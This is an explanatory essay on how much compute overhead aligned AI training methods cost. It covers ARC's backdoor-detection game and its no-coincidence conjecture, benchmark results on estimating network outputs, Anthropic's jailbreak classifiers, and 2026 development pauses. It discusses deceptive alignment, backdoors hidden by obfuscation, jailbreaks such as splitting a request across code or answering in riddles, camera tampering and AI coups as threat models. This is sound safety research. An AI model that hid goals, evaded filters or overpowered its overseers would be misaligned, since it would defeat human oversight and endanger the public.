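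1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* that answers 0 or 1, from a class of functions that both players know.
2. Chance picks an input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

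The defender sees the complete description of the function and can request its outputs on random inputs. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. The defender also judges a particular input rather than the whole model, since other researchers had already shown that some backdoors are undetectable without a specific input to examine.

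How often a defender with unlimited computation wins depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best defender's probability of losing is proportional to *d*ε, up to the 50% it would have by guessing. The defender wins almost every time exactly when ε is far smaller than 1/*d*.

The defender can win by learning the function from examples and predicting its answer on the input in question. Suppose *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. With about 100,000 random examples, a known method predicts the wrong answer at most 1% of the time. The chance that the examples include an input where the attacker changed the answer is at most 10%, and the defender can make this risk negligible by repeating the procedure with new examples and taking a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with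 the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger.

Learning can take exponential time, so a defender limited to polynomial time does worse.

| Functions | Defender's computation | Can the defender win reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Any class | Unlimited | Yes, if ε is far below 1/*d* |
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Polynomial | Yes, if ε is small enough |
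| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | One evaluation of a tree | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| All circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial | No, under certain cryptographic assumptions |

Decision trees, which answer by following a series of yes-or-no questions, are the encouraging case for a builder. Defence takes no longer than running the tree once, so it at most doubles the computation per answer. It is also faster than learning the tree from examples, which suggests that a defender can benefit from examining the tree's structure.

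For circuits, the attacker can use indistinguishability obfuscation to hide the change so that no polynomial-time defender can reliably detect it. Large neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so in the worst case a method that uses only the finished weights fails at this task under even the loosest bound on overhead. The theorem does not rule out "train and explain", because E would have had access to the attacker's steps.

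The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why ARC studied the game. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training to get a chance to misbehave later, much like a model with a secret trigger. But the attacker in the theorem uses cryptography, and nobody has shown that gradient descent would produce anything so well hidden. ARC accepts that how informative the results are depends on the strength of the analogy.

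### Does every surprise have an explanation?

Searching for explanations makes sense only if they exist. ARC believes they do because of a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) makes this precise for reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. The circuits take 3*n* bits and return 3*n* bits. The coincidence, P, is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end this way, and for a random circuit each has a chance of about 1/2ⁿ of giving such an output. The probability that none of them does is about

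(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For *n* = 10, one would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. So if a circuit has property P, it almost certainly has some structure that explains why. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns every final zero into a one.

ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, that takes a circuit and an explanation and meets two conditions:

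- For every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

If the second condition covered every circuit without P, the explanations would be proofs, and the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that equality, which would mean that whenever the "yes" answers to a problem always have short proofs, the "no" answers do too. ARC allows V to make mistakes on 1% of random circuits, so V can accept good evidence that falls short of proof. A later post, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, shows that under an additional assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

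If the conjecture is true, a single formal language can express every kind of structure that produces this coincidence. That would support ARC's belief that trained networks, which are far more accurate than they would be by chance, have explanations too. It would not show that anyone can find those explanations, because V is given the explanation. A competitive method also needs a tighter limit on length than a polynomial one. If the explanation of a trillion-parameter network were as long as the square of its parameter count, just reading it would take about 10²⁴ steps, 100,000 times as long as the estimate should take. ARC thinks that explanations only slightly longer than the circuit would probably be enough.

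ARC says that a disproof might make it lose faith in explaining networks and change direction. One awkward case is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers could find no simple reason for it. The researchers are therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found yet.

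### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi's main worry is that E will have no clear point at which to stop explaining. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data. The full reason lies in American history, which E can't be expected to reconstruct, so E has to accept the pattern as an empirical regularity. But if E may accept regularities, it could also accept that the model behaves nicely whenever somebody asks it to, which would be true of a deceptive model too.

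When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to avoid drawing a line. A scoring rule would reward E for explaining important things within a compute budget set as a percentage of the model's training compute. He argues that nobody knows how to write this rule. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derives both from gravity is better by most standards, so the rule may reward E for rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned.

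Matolcsi writes that once E looks for things the model doesn't know, the search "can take arbitrarily more resources than training the model". This is the kind of counterexample a breaker needs against Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)). The overhead has no limit if E continues until it has explained everything. E could instead stop when its budget runs out, but it may have spent that budget explaining things like gravity without finding the deception.

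Restricting E to what the model knows would help, but Matolcsi doubts that "what the model knows" has a clear meaning. The phrase has no clear meaning for the tiny networks ARC was studying, which find the second-largest number in a list. The restriction also doesn't fit ARC's aim of explaining what really happens. If a model solves problems by running code, its success depends on whether the code interpreter works, which is a fact about the world outside the network.

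Explanations in terms of goals are similarly hard to limit. People explain the food in a shop by saying that competent employees want to stock the shelves. In the same way, one could explain a picture of the diamond by saying that a competent AI wants the camera to show it. That explanation works equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera.

Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of working, while he says ARC's researchers usually gave it 10–20%. He still thinks the research may produce some useful technique.

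### ARC's answers

In 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post that ARC no longer treats any fact about a pure computation as a brute regularity. If a chess program wins 96.2% less often after losing its queen, a mechanistic estimator should be able to derive that figure from the program, the opponent and the rules, more accurately than by playing out a number of games. E may accept brute regularities only in data from outside the computation, and it should prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack", to ones like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

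The reply also drops the scoring rule for choosing what to explain first. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation of about a trillion parameters that helps with any typical question. A very specific question may need extra advice of about the same length as the question. The estimator handles unstructured details when it runs, so E doesn't have to rank them.

This answers the criticism that ARC had no clear target. It mostly replaces Matolcsi's problem about computational overhead with the conjecture he doubts, since the plan now depends on whether E can capture all of a model's learned structure in about the time training takes. The reply concedes that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious. There must also still be a way to determine which facts about the outside data E should model. The proposed solution is for E to learn these facts by minimising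 a prediction error, as the network does, in the hope that it will learn at least whatever the network could have learned.

The Alignment Research Center's overview, which presents one researcher's view, gives a reason to treat the data and the model differently. Gradient descent has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nobody has shaped the world this way unless someone has planted false data. So E can learn from samples how often users ask for help with homework, while the estimator still has to analyze the model's internals.

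The overview is frank about what is missing:

- Its ideas on how to describe structure are "half-baked thoughts", because ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".
- ARC has spent very little time on real-world data.
- Its most neglected question is what to align the model to, which requires a mathematical definition of good behaviour.
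- Nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection, the plan to flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, into a well-defined conjecture.

In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, says it is very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He considers it a much riskier bet that explaining something is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have usually managed to explain them by hand too, which gives him some hope that gradient descent can also do both. He still puts the odds at less than 50-50, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

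ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Its test cases include AlgZoo, a set of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Christiano says that explaining those would be a huge milestone. He thinks there is a fair chance that, if the approach fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. In the comments on his post, he says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

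## Measuring the overhead factor

Only experiments can show whether a bounded overhead factor is closer to 1.01 or to 101, and such experiments are easy to get wrong.

### From training runs to a trend

The measurement has four steps:

1. Match performance. Train the benchmark with several different budgets and record how well each model does. Then train the aligned method once, and read off the budget with which the benchmark would have done equally well.
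2. Divide the aligned method's compute by that budget. The result is c at that scale.
3. Repeat at several scales, tuning both methods equally carefully each time.
4. Fit a curve to the results and extend it to the scale that matters.

Small errors in the first step become large errors in c, because performance usually improves slowly with compute. If the benchmark's error rate is proportional to T^−0.05, a 1% mistake in measuring it shifts the matching budget by about 22%, so a measured c of 1.2 could occur even when the true c is 1. A badly tuned benchmark also makes the measured c too low. If better tuning would have halved the benchmark's compute, the true c is twice the measured one.

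Here is an example with invented data. A developer finds that c is 1.2 at 10²² operations and 1.5 at 10²⁴. If c follows a power law, it grows by a factor of 1.25 for every hundredfold increase in compute:

c = 1.5 × (T_B / 10²⁴)^0.048

At 10²⁷ operations, this gives a factor of about 2.1, and the curve has no upper limit. A developer who had stopped at 10²² would have reported a 20% overhead and seen no sign that it was growing.

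Two measurements can't settle the shape of the curve, however. All four of these pass through both points:

| Assumed trend | c at 10²⁶ | c at 10²⁷ | c at 10³⁰ | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c levels off at 1.6 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.60 | Yes |
| c rises by 0.15 with each tenfold increase | 1.80 | 1.95 | 2.4 | No |
| c follows a power law | 1.88 | 2.1 | 2.9 | No |
| The extra cost, c − 1, follows a power law | 2.25 | 3.0 | 8.8 | No |

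A third measurement at 10²⁶ would easily separate the first row from the last, but the two middle rows differ by only 4% there. If both original measurements could be off by 5%, the power law's prediction at 10²⁷ could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.6. Even a perfect fit would describe only the kinds of model that somebody trained, while the breaker may choose any plausible model.

### Amplification against direct training

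*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) made an early comparison of this kind for iterated amplification, using five toy puzzles. These included finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points, and working out where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. A hand-written program, in place of a person, split each question into easier ones. For example, it can split repeating a shuffle 20 times into repeating it 10 times and then 10 times more. A second model learned to imitate this program, so the program had to run less often.

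The benchmark was a model trained directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The computation doubles because amplification must also produce its training answers. Each answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to each of the two models and is then used about ten times in training, so producing an answer takes about as long as learning from it. The overhead factor is therefore about twice the ratio of amplification's training steps to the benchmark's. If amplification needed 20% more steps, the factor would be about 2.4. Elapsed time didn't increase, because a second machine produced the answers in parallel.

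Amplification needed far less supervision than direct training. The program split 6,000 to 24,000 questions per puzzle into subquestions, whereas direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. Direct training was also a demanding benchmark, because nobody has a supply of correct answers for the tasks amplification is meant for.

But these results give c at only one scale, because every puzzle used the same network design. The factor of 2 also depends on how many subquestions each question needs. If an answer took 100 calls instead of 10, and training still used it ten times, producing answers would take about ten times as long as learning from them, and c would be around 11. The experiments also couldn't test the breaker's main objection, that some knowledge can't be split into pieces, because the puzzles were chosen to be easy to split.

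### Random networks

More recent measurements concern one part of ARC's plan, the mechanistic estimator. They compare it with random sampling, because the matching sampling principle requires the estimator to do as well as sampling with about the same amount of compute.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Both the weights and the inputs are random. The estimator receives the weights of one network and has to estimate its average output over the random inputs.

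The method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the whole input distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any input. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero.

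For example, suppose a single neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with 0. A formula gives the exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a deeper network, the distributions are no longer exact bell curves, so the estimator also tracks higher cumulants up to some order K. A larger K usually gives a more accurate estimate but takes more computation.

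Wu and colleagues compared the two methods at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. They took the average of about 17 billion samples per network as the true answer. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best versions had the following results:

- With 2 hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's.
- With 4 hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower.
- With 8 hidden layers, the method began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4.

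Sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so cumulant propagation with 2 hidden layers needs about a thousandth of the computation that sampling needs for the same accuracy.

The team also varied the width *n* from 4 to 256 neurons and found that, in wide networks, the squared error falls as 1/*n*ᴷ, as their theory predicts. For a fixed number of layers, they proved that their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to *n*, if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments mostly used the one in the example above. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, so doubling the depth would raise this limit 16-fold when K is 4. The overhead relative to sampling therefore falls as networks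 get wider and rises as they get deeper, and nobody knows whether an estimator can match sampling if depth grows in proportion to width.

The results for rare events matter most for safety. The team changed the last layer so that each output was the probability of an unusual event, and gave the estimator about as much computation as 5,695 samples. The estimator's typical error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, and it beat every competing method for events up to nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695. This is some evidence, at least in random networks, for ARC's hope that estimators that match sampling on ordinary averages will do much better on rare failures.

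Two other results are less encouraging. In a small experiment, the team used its estimates to train a network of width 8 to copy one of width 16, but the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms are also often slower than sampling in elapsed time, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

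The method also doesn't yet work on trained networks. It relies on distributions staying close to bell curves, and training can make a few specific higher-order departures from that shape important. ARC hopes to identify these departures using an explanation built up during training.

### Random products

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center also described "relatively general methods" for averages of random products. Its earlier problems about half-spaces and random logical formulas have this form, because each condition or clause contributes a factor of 1 or 0.

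A less obvious case is the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To compute it, one picks one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the entries, and adds up the products for every such choice. A 10 × 10 grid has 3,628,800 choices, and every known exact method takes exponential time. But the permanent equals the number of choices times the average product, so one can estimate it by sampling. The Alignment Research Center reports a mechanistic method that is competitive with sampling when each entry is randomly +1 or −1.

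Competing with sampling is a weaker claim than the thousandfold saving for shallow networks. The methods also depend on a symmetry in how the random factors are drawn. In 2025 ARC could handle half-spaces whose directions favoured one axis, but had no general solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary bell-curve distribution.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started a public contest in 2026 with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to find out whether outsiders could improve on its algorithms. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The contest allows any method, including sampling, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

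The rules of the contest, as AIcrowd gives them, come close to measuring overhead directly. Special software counts the program's operations. If the program uses C operations out of a budget of B, its score on a network is

squared error × max(0.5, C/B)

and lower is better. A sampler that uses half as much computation has twice the error, so its score doesn't change. The score therefore measures error times compute, and the ratio between two samplers' scores is the ratio of the compute they need for equal accuracy. Programs get no extra credit for using less than half the budget, and a program that exceeds the budget gets the score for answering 0 everywhere.

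| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Budget in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | about 2.2 × 10¹² |

At two operations per weight, each budget is enough for about 65,000 runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists prizes of $50,000 for the first phase and $100,000 for the second.

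Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. The best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial digest by a participant, helps explain why. It reports that cumulant propagation with K = 3 beat sampling by a factor of 46 in networks with 4 layers but by only 1.3 in networks with 32, where it also became unstable. Simpler versions that track only averages and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated averages, and later layers pass it on without shrinking it.

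*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by the participant skye_nygaard (2026), describes one of the best documented entries. In these networks, doubling the input doubles the output, so a formula can account for the input's length and only its direction needs testing. The entry runs the network on a fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread directions instead of random ones. It scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ on the 50 public networks, 4.2 times better than its Monte Carlo reference. It passes ARC's rough test for a mechanistic algorithm because it uses no randomness, but all its information about the network comes from running it, so the test is evidently too loose.

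According to the census, the top entries on the public leaderboard had squared errors roughly 100 times smaller than these published entries did, but those contestants published nothing about their methods. AIcrowd planned to rerun the entries on new networks, which would show whether such scores depended on the public networks.

For Phase 2, which accepts entries until 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant propagation would be more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the 4-layer networks where Wu and colleagues easily beat sampling. A win by a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would therefore be useful to ARC but wouldn't show that such methods can handle deep networks.

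The organisers also made the rules for counting compute stricter. In Phase 1, contestants could run computations outside the counting software, and these were counted by elapsed time. Phase 2 forbids this, because comparing methods at equal compute only makes sense if everyone's operations are counted in the same way. Anyone who measures c for a complete training method also has to count operations consistently, but on a larger scale.

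### Safety methods in use

Developers already accept the overhead of some safety measures, and a few have published it. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. One classifier screens the user's input and another screens the model's output.

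Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite an overhead of 23% for this first system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which makes c about 1.23 for each answer. The system also refused 0.38% of real traffic. They then found attacks that got past it, some by scattering a request across pieces of code and others by having the model answer in riddles that looked innocent on their own. To catch these, they replaced both classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the question. This fixed much of the problem but used 50% more compute than their version of the old system, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

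The final system first uses a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes only about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

| System | Added compute, relative to the old system | Serious attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
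|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the old filter's overhead, not of the guarded model's compute. If the rebuilt old system also added 23%, the new one would add about 0.8%, and c would be about 1.008. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models.

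This small overhead is a considerable achievement, but the method doesn't meet the worst-case requirement. The filter stops users from misusing a model but doesn't address the model's own objectives. It also works because people can recognise and label instructions for making a weapon, whereas ELK concerns plans that people can't judge even when they see them.

The evidence for safety is also statistical. In about 198,000 attempts, paid attackers found one serious attack on the final system and none that worked on all eight test questions. That is a good result for a product, but under builder-breaker rules, one attack is enough to reject a method.

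The overhead is low partly because the larger classifier is much smaller than the models it might one day have to guard. Sending more exchanges to it can raise the compute per answer only so far. If the probe sent it every exchange instead of 5.5%, the filter would still use only about 64% as much compute as the old one. But a more capable model might write harmful answers that a classifier of this size can't recognise. The classifier would then have to grow with the model, and a measurement on one generation of models doesn't show how fast.

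## How large an overhead to accept

The acceptable size of the overhead factor c depends on how developers behave. A factor of 2 is a nuisance if every competitor accepts it too, but it may ruin a company that accepts it alone. Even a reliable measurement of c is therefore not enough for a developer to decide whether to adopt an aligned method. Much of the disagreement about how large c can be concerns how much delay developers will tolerate.

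### From factors to delay

An aligned method with a factor of 2 needs twice the compute for the same model. If budgets keep growing, the developer can afford that model once its budget has doubled. With budgets that grow *g*-fold a year,

delay in years = ln c / ln *g*

*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The table also gives the delay for two slower growth rates. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. A developer whose spending stays flat gets only the growth in performance per dollar.

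| Overhead factor | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 2.5× a year | Delay at 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2 days | 4 days | 9 days |
| 1.1 | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 3 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 101 | 2.9 years | 5 years | 11.6 years |

If c stays constant and budgets keep growing at the same rate, the lag stays constant too. A developer with an overhead factor of 2 trains each model five months after a competitor who ignores alignment, and is still five months behind a decade later. With a quadratic method, a fivefold increase in budget, which is about a year's growth, lets the developer match a benchmark only about 2.2 times larger, so the developer falls another six months behind every year.

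How much overhead a developer can accept on its own depends on its lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A three-month lead covers an overhead factor of about 1.5, a six-month lead about 2.2 and a one-year lead about 5. So the factor of 2 that ARC called small would probably use up an American company's whole lead over its nearest rival.

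### What the conversion leaves out

The formula assumes that the developer waits. A rich developer could instead pay more to rent twice as many chips and train the model on time. A company that already spends everything it can raise can't do this. The formula also leaves out any extra compute per answer.

Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and will reach the longest length that makes economic sense, about nine months, by around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a twofold overhead would equal six and a half months of growth. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Once they hold a large share of the world's chips, their growth will depend more directly on total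 production, which would make the table's middle column more realistic.

Better algorithms, by contrast, shorten the delay that a given overhead causes. If they make each operation three times as productive every year while the budget grows fivefold, the budget is worth 15 times as much each year. An overhead of a factor of 2 then causes a delay of only three months. But c rises if the aligned method can't use the new algorithms, as in the earlier example of the new optimiser.

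A lag also matters more when progress is fast. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted an investigation at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR believed that help from AI explained much of the change. At that pace, a developer who is five months behind misses as much progress as one who was ten months behind a year earlier. If the best model also speeds up work on the next one, a competitor who skips the overhead gets that help first, so even a constant-factor overhead could produce a growing lag.

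### Christiano's target and his forecast

Christiano wants an overhead factor so close to 1 that the lag doesn't matter. At 1.01 the lag is about two days, and nobody has to persuade a developer to accept it. In a forum exchange about whether people can align AI made by gradient descent or other messy searches, he said he wanted a recipe that turns the products of a research programme, such as its hardware, type of model and optimisation algorithms, into a harmless AI as good as anything the programme would otherwise have built. The extra work should ideally grow more slowly than the work that went into the programme. He had first asked for a fixed amount of extra work, but withdrew that requirement as too strong.

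He suspected that such recipes exist for some programmes but not others. He thought a negative answer would still be useful, because if he could show that a programme was dangerous in this way, he expected he could convince people to treat it with care.

Christiano has also forecast what developers will pay if the cheap recipe doesn't arrive. In December 2022 he discussed this with a critic from Conjecture, an AI company whose staff were debating several alignment researchers. The critic expected a race to the bottom. Christiano asked whether that meant too little investment in alignment or an unwillingness to slow down, and gave his own numbers for both:

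- He expected developers to put 5–50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked.
- If the risks looked significant but subtle, he expected concern about them to delay AI by 3–6 months.
- In the median case among those he considered really bad, he expected a delay of 1–2 years. Beyond that, he thought, institutions and politics would make further delay hard.

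The critic expected only 1–5% of investment to go to alignment. If all of that money paid for overhead, c would be between 1.01 and 1.05, a lag of 2 to 12 days. Christiano's range would put c between 1.05 and 2, a lag of 12 days to five months. Much of the money would go to research instead, so these figures are upper limits on the overhead it could cover.

The two men disagreed less about delay. The critic accepted Christiano's figures but thought they owed a lot to the leading companies of the time being worried about the risk. His main objection was that the money would be wasted. He argued that funders can't easily recognise good alignment work, and that it is hard to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations after a small accident. Christiano replied that this was a separate problem from a race to the bottom, since a company could devote 30% of its resources to alignment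 and still use them badly. That seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from a budget share. A developer who spends half its budget on ineffective safety work lags as much as one with c = 2 and still doesn't have an aligned model.

They also disagreed about what would make developers slow down. Christiano expected tests suggesting that an existing system might succeed in a coup, and laboratory cases in which an AI behaves well until it is clever enough to overpower its overseer. He thought this evidence would be enough for the major companies. The critic expected the companies to dismiss the laboratory cases as artificial, and expected a real system not to attempt a coup until it was likely to succeed.

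### Untidy reasons for a high cost

Another critic, writing in the forum exchange, doubted that theory would settle the matter. He thought that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so researchers are unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody can build one. But he expected aligned AIs to take far more time and resources to build than unaligned ones, for many "messy" reasons. An AI with complicated human values is more complicated, which makes it harder to design, maintain and secure. If people help to control it, an attacker can target them. Developers also have to preserve its values every time they improve the design, which is difficult when nobody can write those values down.

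A count of training operations would leave out almost all of these costs, and no move in the worst-case game would expose them, because the breaker describes models, not software projects. The critic's claim is also hard to test because he gave no figures, and such costs may shrink once the first company has worked out how to do the job.

Christiano argued that a proof that one kind of AI is impossible to align with low overhead would cover a tiny part of the space of designs, so anyone who wanted to keep building could say that some other design would work. Positive results have a similar weakness. Even if researchers can align the products of programmes A and B, somebody may combine the two into a system that no known method aligns. Christiano proposed handling A, then B, then the combination, starting with the combinations that people seemed most likely to use. He admitted that this had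 little chance of success without new abstractions.

The critic didn't dismiss such research as useless, but he wanted people to also pursue other ways of reducing the risk, especially ways that don't depend on low-overhead alignment being possible. Christiano largely agreed, and named better institutions as a serious contender. They still differed on how much to bet on the research, because Christiano thought a clear answer, positive or negative, was likely enough to make the search the most valuable thing to work on.

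### Making everybody pay

If every developer has the same overhead, none falls behind the others, and a much larger c becomes tolerable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, would accept a very long delay if it applied to everyone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

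Lifland wants the time for research and doesn't discuss overhead factors. But anyone willing to wait years for an aligned method should also be willing to use one whose overhead delays them by years. If computing budgets kept growing fivefold a year, a three-year delay would allow an overhead factor of 125, enough for the factor of 101 that looked hopeless for a single company. Ten years would allow a factor of about ten million, which is still too little for an exponential method. If the overhead doubled with every trillion parameters, as in the earlier example, a factor of ten million would not be enough for a model with 24 trillion. Under an agreement that limited compute, the same delay would allow even less overhead.

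A large overhead factor also makes the agreement harder to enforce. At c = 1.1, a developer that cheats by omitting the safeguards needs 91% of the compute of the largest aligned run to match its performance, and few organisations have that much. At c = 101 it needs about 1%, roughly what a leading developer used three years before. Inspectors would have to watch many more organisations, and each would have more to gain by cheating. Coordination and low-overhead methods are therefore only partly substitutes, because lower overhead makes coordination easier.

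Amodei (2026) takes a middle position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. He does want a law that limits the speed of development. One of his proposals, which Lifland quotes, is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model may help improve its successors. Lifland's model predicts that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland considers this helpful but too short.

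In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. He adds that liability isn't enough, since companies' incentives don't match the public's interests. Developers need binding rules because a company that skips a costly safeguard gets the whole benefit of being first, while the harm from an uncontrolled AI would fall mostly on other people.

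### The pauses of 2026

Several developers delayed their work for safety in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little over two weeks before giving access to a limited set of users. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's leaders later wrote that this came at a "real competitive cost" and that the company was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited this competitive disadvantage to argue for common standards.

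Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make later ones more capable.

The table lists these delays alongside the proposals and forecasts. The last column gives the overhead factor that would cause the same lag, assuming compute grows fivefold a year.

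| Delay | Length | Equivalent c |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps to build the next | 14 days | 1.06 |
| OpenAI's pause before releasing GPT-6 Astra | A little over two weeks | About 1.07 |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks | 1.2 |
| Waiting period that Amodei wants in law | 60–90 days | 1.3–1.5 |
| Christiano's forecast if the risks look subtle | 3–6 months | 1.5–2.2 |
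| Christiano's forecast for his median bad case | 1–2 years | 5–25 |

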